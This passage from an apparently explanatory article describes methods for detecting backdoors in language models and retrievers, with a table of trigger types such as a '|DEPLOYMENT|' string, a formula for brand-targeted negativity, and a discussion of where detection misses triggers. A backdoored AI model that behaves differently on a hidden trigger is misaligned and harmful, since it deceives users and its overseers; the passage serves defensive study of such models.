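The defender doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly, because prompts close to it can also get high scores. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects and ranked the groups. The table shows how well the top ten picked out groups related to the backdoor. A perfect ranking would get 1, and a random one about 0.01 to 0.02.

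| What activates the backdoor | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| A user in acute emotional distress | 0.62 |
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 0.44 |
| "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | 0.34 |
| A claim to work for the federal government, together with a policy question | 0.32 |

All four scores are far above chance, and three of the triggers can occur in ordinary language, so the method is more promising for natural triggers than a search for a fixed string. The researchers report that an attacker who knew about the method couldn't hide the difference without weakening the backdoor.

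But the language model that wrote the test prompts was told to include a few subjects close to the triggers. The researchers expected any large collection of prompts to contain such subjects, but the method can't reveal a backdoor if no test prompt comes close to its subject.

A common brand name could cause the opposite problem. If ten of the 10,000 training prompts mention an iPhone, the copy could learn from them how the suspect responds to the name, and the difference between the two models might shrink. An operator could remove every prompt that mentions an iPhone, but then even a clean model's answers about iPhones might look unusual. Removing prompts about several other phone brands too would give the operator a baseline. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test this.

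For opinions about a brand, it may be easier to compare the answers. The operator asks both models the same questions about the iPhone and about other phones, counts the negative answers, and computes

excess = (suspect − trusted, for the iPhone) − (suspect − trusted, for other phones)

If the suspect model is negative about the iPhone in 25% of answers and the trusted model in 8%, the difference is 17 percentage points. If the figures for other phones are 12% and 9%, that difference is 3 points, and the excess for the iPhone is 17 − 3 = 14 points. Subtracting the difference for other phones allows for a suspect model that is more critical of phones in general. With 100 questions about each of 1,000 brands, chance alone would produce an excess this large for at most a few brands.

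Even a large excess doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. The suspect model might have newer training data that includes reports of a real battery fault. It would then have learned the complaints in the ordinary way, but would still produce them whenever someone mentioned the phone, as a backdoored model would. An investigator would have to check whether the complaints are true and whether the training data explain them. The comparison could also show no difference despite a backdoor, because the trusted model might have picked up the same planted text from the web.

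### Retrievers have no text to inspect

BAIT, Microsoft's scanner and the matched-copy method were tested on language models that generate text. BAIT can't work on an embedding retriever, which doesn't predict a next token, and Microsoft's scanner depends on the model repeating its training examples. The matched-copy method might be adaptable, since a retriever also has activations, but that would need testing.

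A retriever can return only the passages in its knowledge base, a long but finite list, which helps the defender. The operator can therefore use the comparison of searches with and without a brand name as a kind of trigger inversion by extending it to the whole vocabulary. Adding each of 30,000 words to 50 varied questions requires 1.5 million query embeddings but no text generation.

Running the same searches on a trusted retriever would help explain the results. The operator should compare the retrieved passages, not the two models' embeddings. A genuine iPhone guide should rank highly with both retrievers, but the passage about Pavia Cathedral appeared for "author" only with the backdoored one. If a backdoor favours irrelevant passages in general, the two sets of results should overlap much less when the trigger is present.

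This test would miss triggers that aren't single words, such as grammatical errors, unless the operator added them to the list. It could also miss a backdoor that promotes a document the attacker hasn't planted yet. The operator would have to repeat the test as the knowledge base grows, or look for words that move the query's embedding unusually far even when the retrieved passages seem normal.
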